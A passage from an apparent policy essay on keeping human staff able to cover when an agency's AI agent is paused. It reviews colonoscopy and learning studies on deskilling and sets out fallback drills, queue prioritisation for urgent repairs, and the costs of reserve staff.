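This small study had ten participants, chosen because they used language models heavily, and six were students. It relied on their own reports and did not measure the quality or quantity of their work. Oh and colleagues also caution against treating the difficulties as a loss of skill. They think people had arranged their work around instant help, so losing it would be disruptive even for someone who had forgotten nothing. The housing agency could solve part of that problem by listing tasks that can wait and assigning a colleague to answer questions that day.

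The best-known measurement of professionals' work without AI comes from colonoscopy, a bowel examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A Polish study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

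This was an observational study, so something other than the software may explain the fall. The two groups of patients differed, and Zhou thinks some effect of those differences probably remains even after the researchers' adjustments. The researchers also didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. But the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, and that difference alone should have raised the rate rather than lowered it.

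*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the field evidence of skill loss "one contested observational study". It adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, which would be odd if the doctors had lost skill. This objection is only partly convincing, because one of those measures, the average number of adenomas per examination, dropped from 0.54 to 0.43. That fall of about a fifth is similar to the main result and narrowly missed statistical significance. The other measure, the number of advanced adenomas, which matter more to patients, hardly changed.

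A newer Norwegian trial found no significant loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
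|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their results afterwards, adjusted for differences between patients, were about the same as before. The trial could have missed a modest change, particularly since three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors had not measurably improved with the software, so they may never have come to depend on it.

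The two study designs also correspond to different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. When an agency pauses its agent without warning, its officers are like the Polish doctors, at least for the first few days. If Pedersen and colleagues are right, the officers' unassisted work would be weakest when the queue is longest.

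Other colonoscopy studies contrast with the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the software was introduced, although the doctors could have improved over that time anyway. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at six doctors' independent work and found better quality among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few to separate the effect of training from that of individual talent.

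Two recent studies are more relevant to new staff. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), participants who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone. People who reasoned more for themselves while it was available made larger gains in ability, but this was a correlation. Participants' scores with AI also overestimated what they could do alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports that people who had AI for the first 12 problems later solved fewer and skipped more than people who never had it. Some people in the AI group may have been unable to do fractions from the start, since they could have used AI to pass the screening questions. A second experiment addressed this problem.

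These tasks are short and very different from a career in a housing office. But an officer who joined after the agent arrived may never have assessed a rebate by hand, so she would have no old skill to fall back on. A manager planning for a pause can rely only on the number of cases officers complete without the agent's help, which the agency can measure.

### Rehearsing the fallback

The agency can start by having officers do some of the agent's work by hand, as the Government of Canada recommends, without switching anything off. If they assess 30 real rebate applications without seeing the agent's results, the agency learns how long each one takes and which mistakes people make, but not what happens when sixty tenants call while the officers are working.

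The agency needs scheduled manual runs for that. It might switch off one function for two hours on a quiet day, then try a busy morning, and later hold a run without warning the shift. It should decide beforehand when to abandon the test, for instance if a report of a leak has waited ten minutes. A run on an ordinary day would not have revealed Waymo's problem, so staff should also simulate a surge by having colleagues make 100 calls in ten minutes.

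The other fallbacks need their own tests. Someone can report an imaginary leak on the web form and see whether the plumber's phone rings. To test deferral, staff can extend the deadline on a test account and check at the end of the month that the rent system hasn't charged a late fee.

During each manual run, the agency should record:

- the time from switching off the agent to an officer taking the first contact
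- the average time per contact
- the typical and longest waits, with urgent cases counted separately
- how many people gave up
- how many errors a second officer finds in a sample
- which logins, forms and telephone numbers didn't work
- how long the backlog took to clear.

The average time per contact should go back into the Erlang formula. If a run shows that officers at the large landlord now need eight minutes per contact, the landlord has to find at least 17 people or get the average back down to six minutes.

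None of the studies above establishes how often people need to practise, and Shelby gives no interval. A landlord could start with a practice run every three months and rotate the officers who take part. If the officers are noticeably slower each time, the landlord should hold runs more often. The runs should include the evening shift and anyone who has joined since the last run, because managers may otherwise keep testing the same four experienced people.

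### Putting urgent cases first

Suppose 12 of the landlord's 120 contacts an hour are urgent, and the five officers always take an urgent one next. The officers finish 50 contacts an hour, so an urgent case waits 1/(50 − 12) hours on average, or about 95 seconds, even while the rest of the queue grows by 70 an hour. Without priority, an urgent caller three hours into the pause would join behind 210 people and wait over four hours.

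So five officers can be a fallback for leaks, though not for the whole service, if the landlord can tell which cases are urgent. If it asks callers to press 1 for an emergency and half of them do, officers who can take 50 calls an hour will get 60 "urgent" ones, and the tenant with the leak is stuck waiting again. An officer could instead ask each caller one question, such as whether water is coming in now. At 20 seconds per caller, that takes 40 minutes of every hour, which is most of one officer's time.

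### Is it worth paying for spare staff?

The case against keeping people in reserve looks strong. The landlord needs ten more officers during a pause than on a normal day. At $40 an hour each for 2,000 hours, they would cost $800,000 a year. If the agent is unavailable for 0.5 per cent of working hours, they would be needed for only ten hours a year. They would then take about 700 contacts that the five regular officers couldn't, at a cost of over $1,100 per contact. Most of those contacts could wait until the next day, and the landlord could spend the money on repairs.

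This is a good argument against keeping ten people on permanent standby, but the landlord could instead train ten employees who normally inspect flats or collect rent, and call on them when the agent stops. Each year, two days of training and practice per person would cost $6,400, and ten hours per person covering outages would cost another $4,000, for a total of about $15 per contact. The true cost is somewhat higher, since a cancelled inspection may be worth more than an hour's wages.

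The landlord could also keep two or three more permanent officers than the agent's normal work requires, and have them recheck uncontested refusals to stay in practice.

Borrowing staff works poorly when the agent is stopped for several weeks, because their own work still has to be done. A gas inspection can move from Tuesday to Thursday, but not to next month if the boiler is overdue for a safety check. Before the landlord puts ten people on the list, it has to work out how long it can spare each of them.
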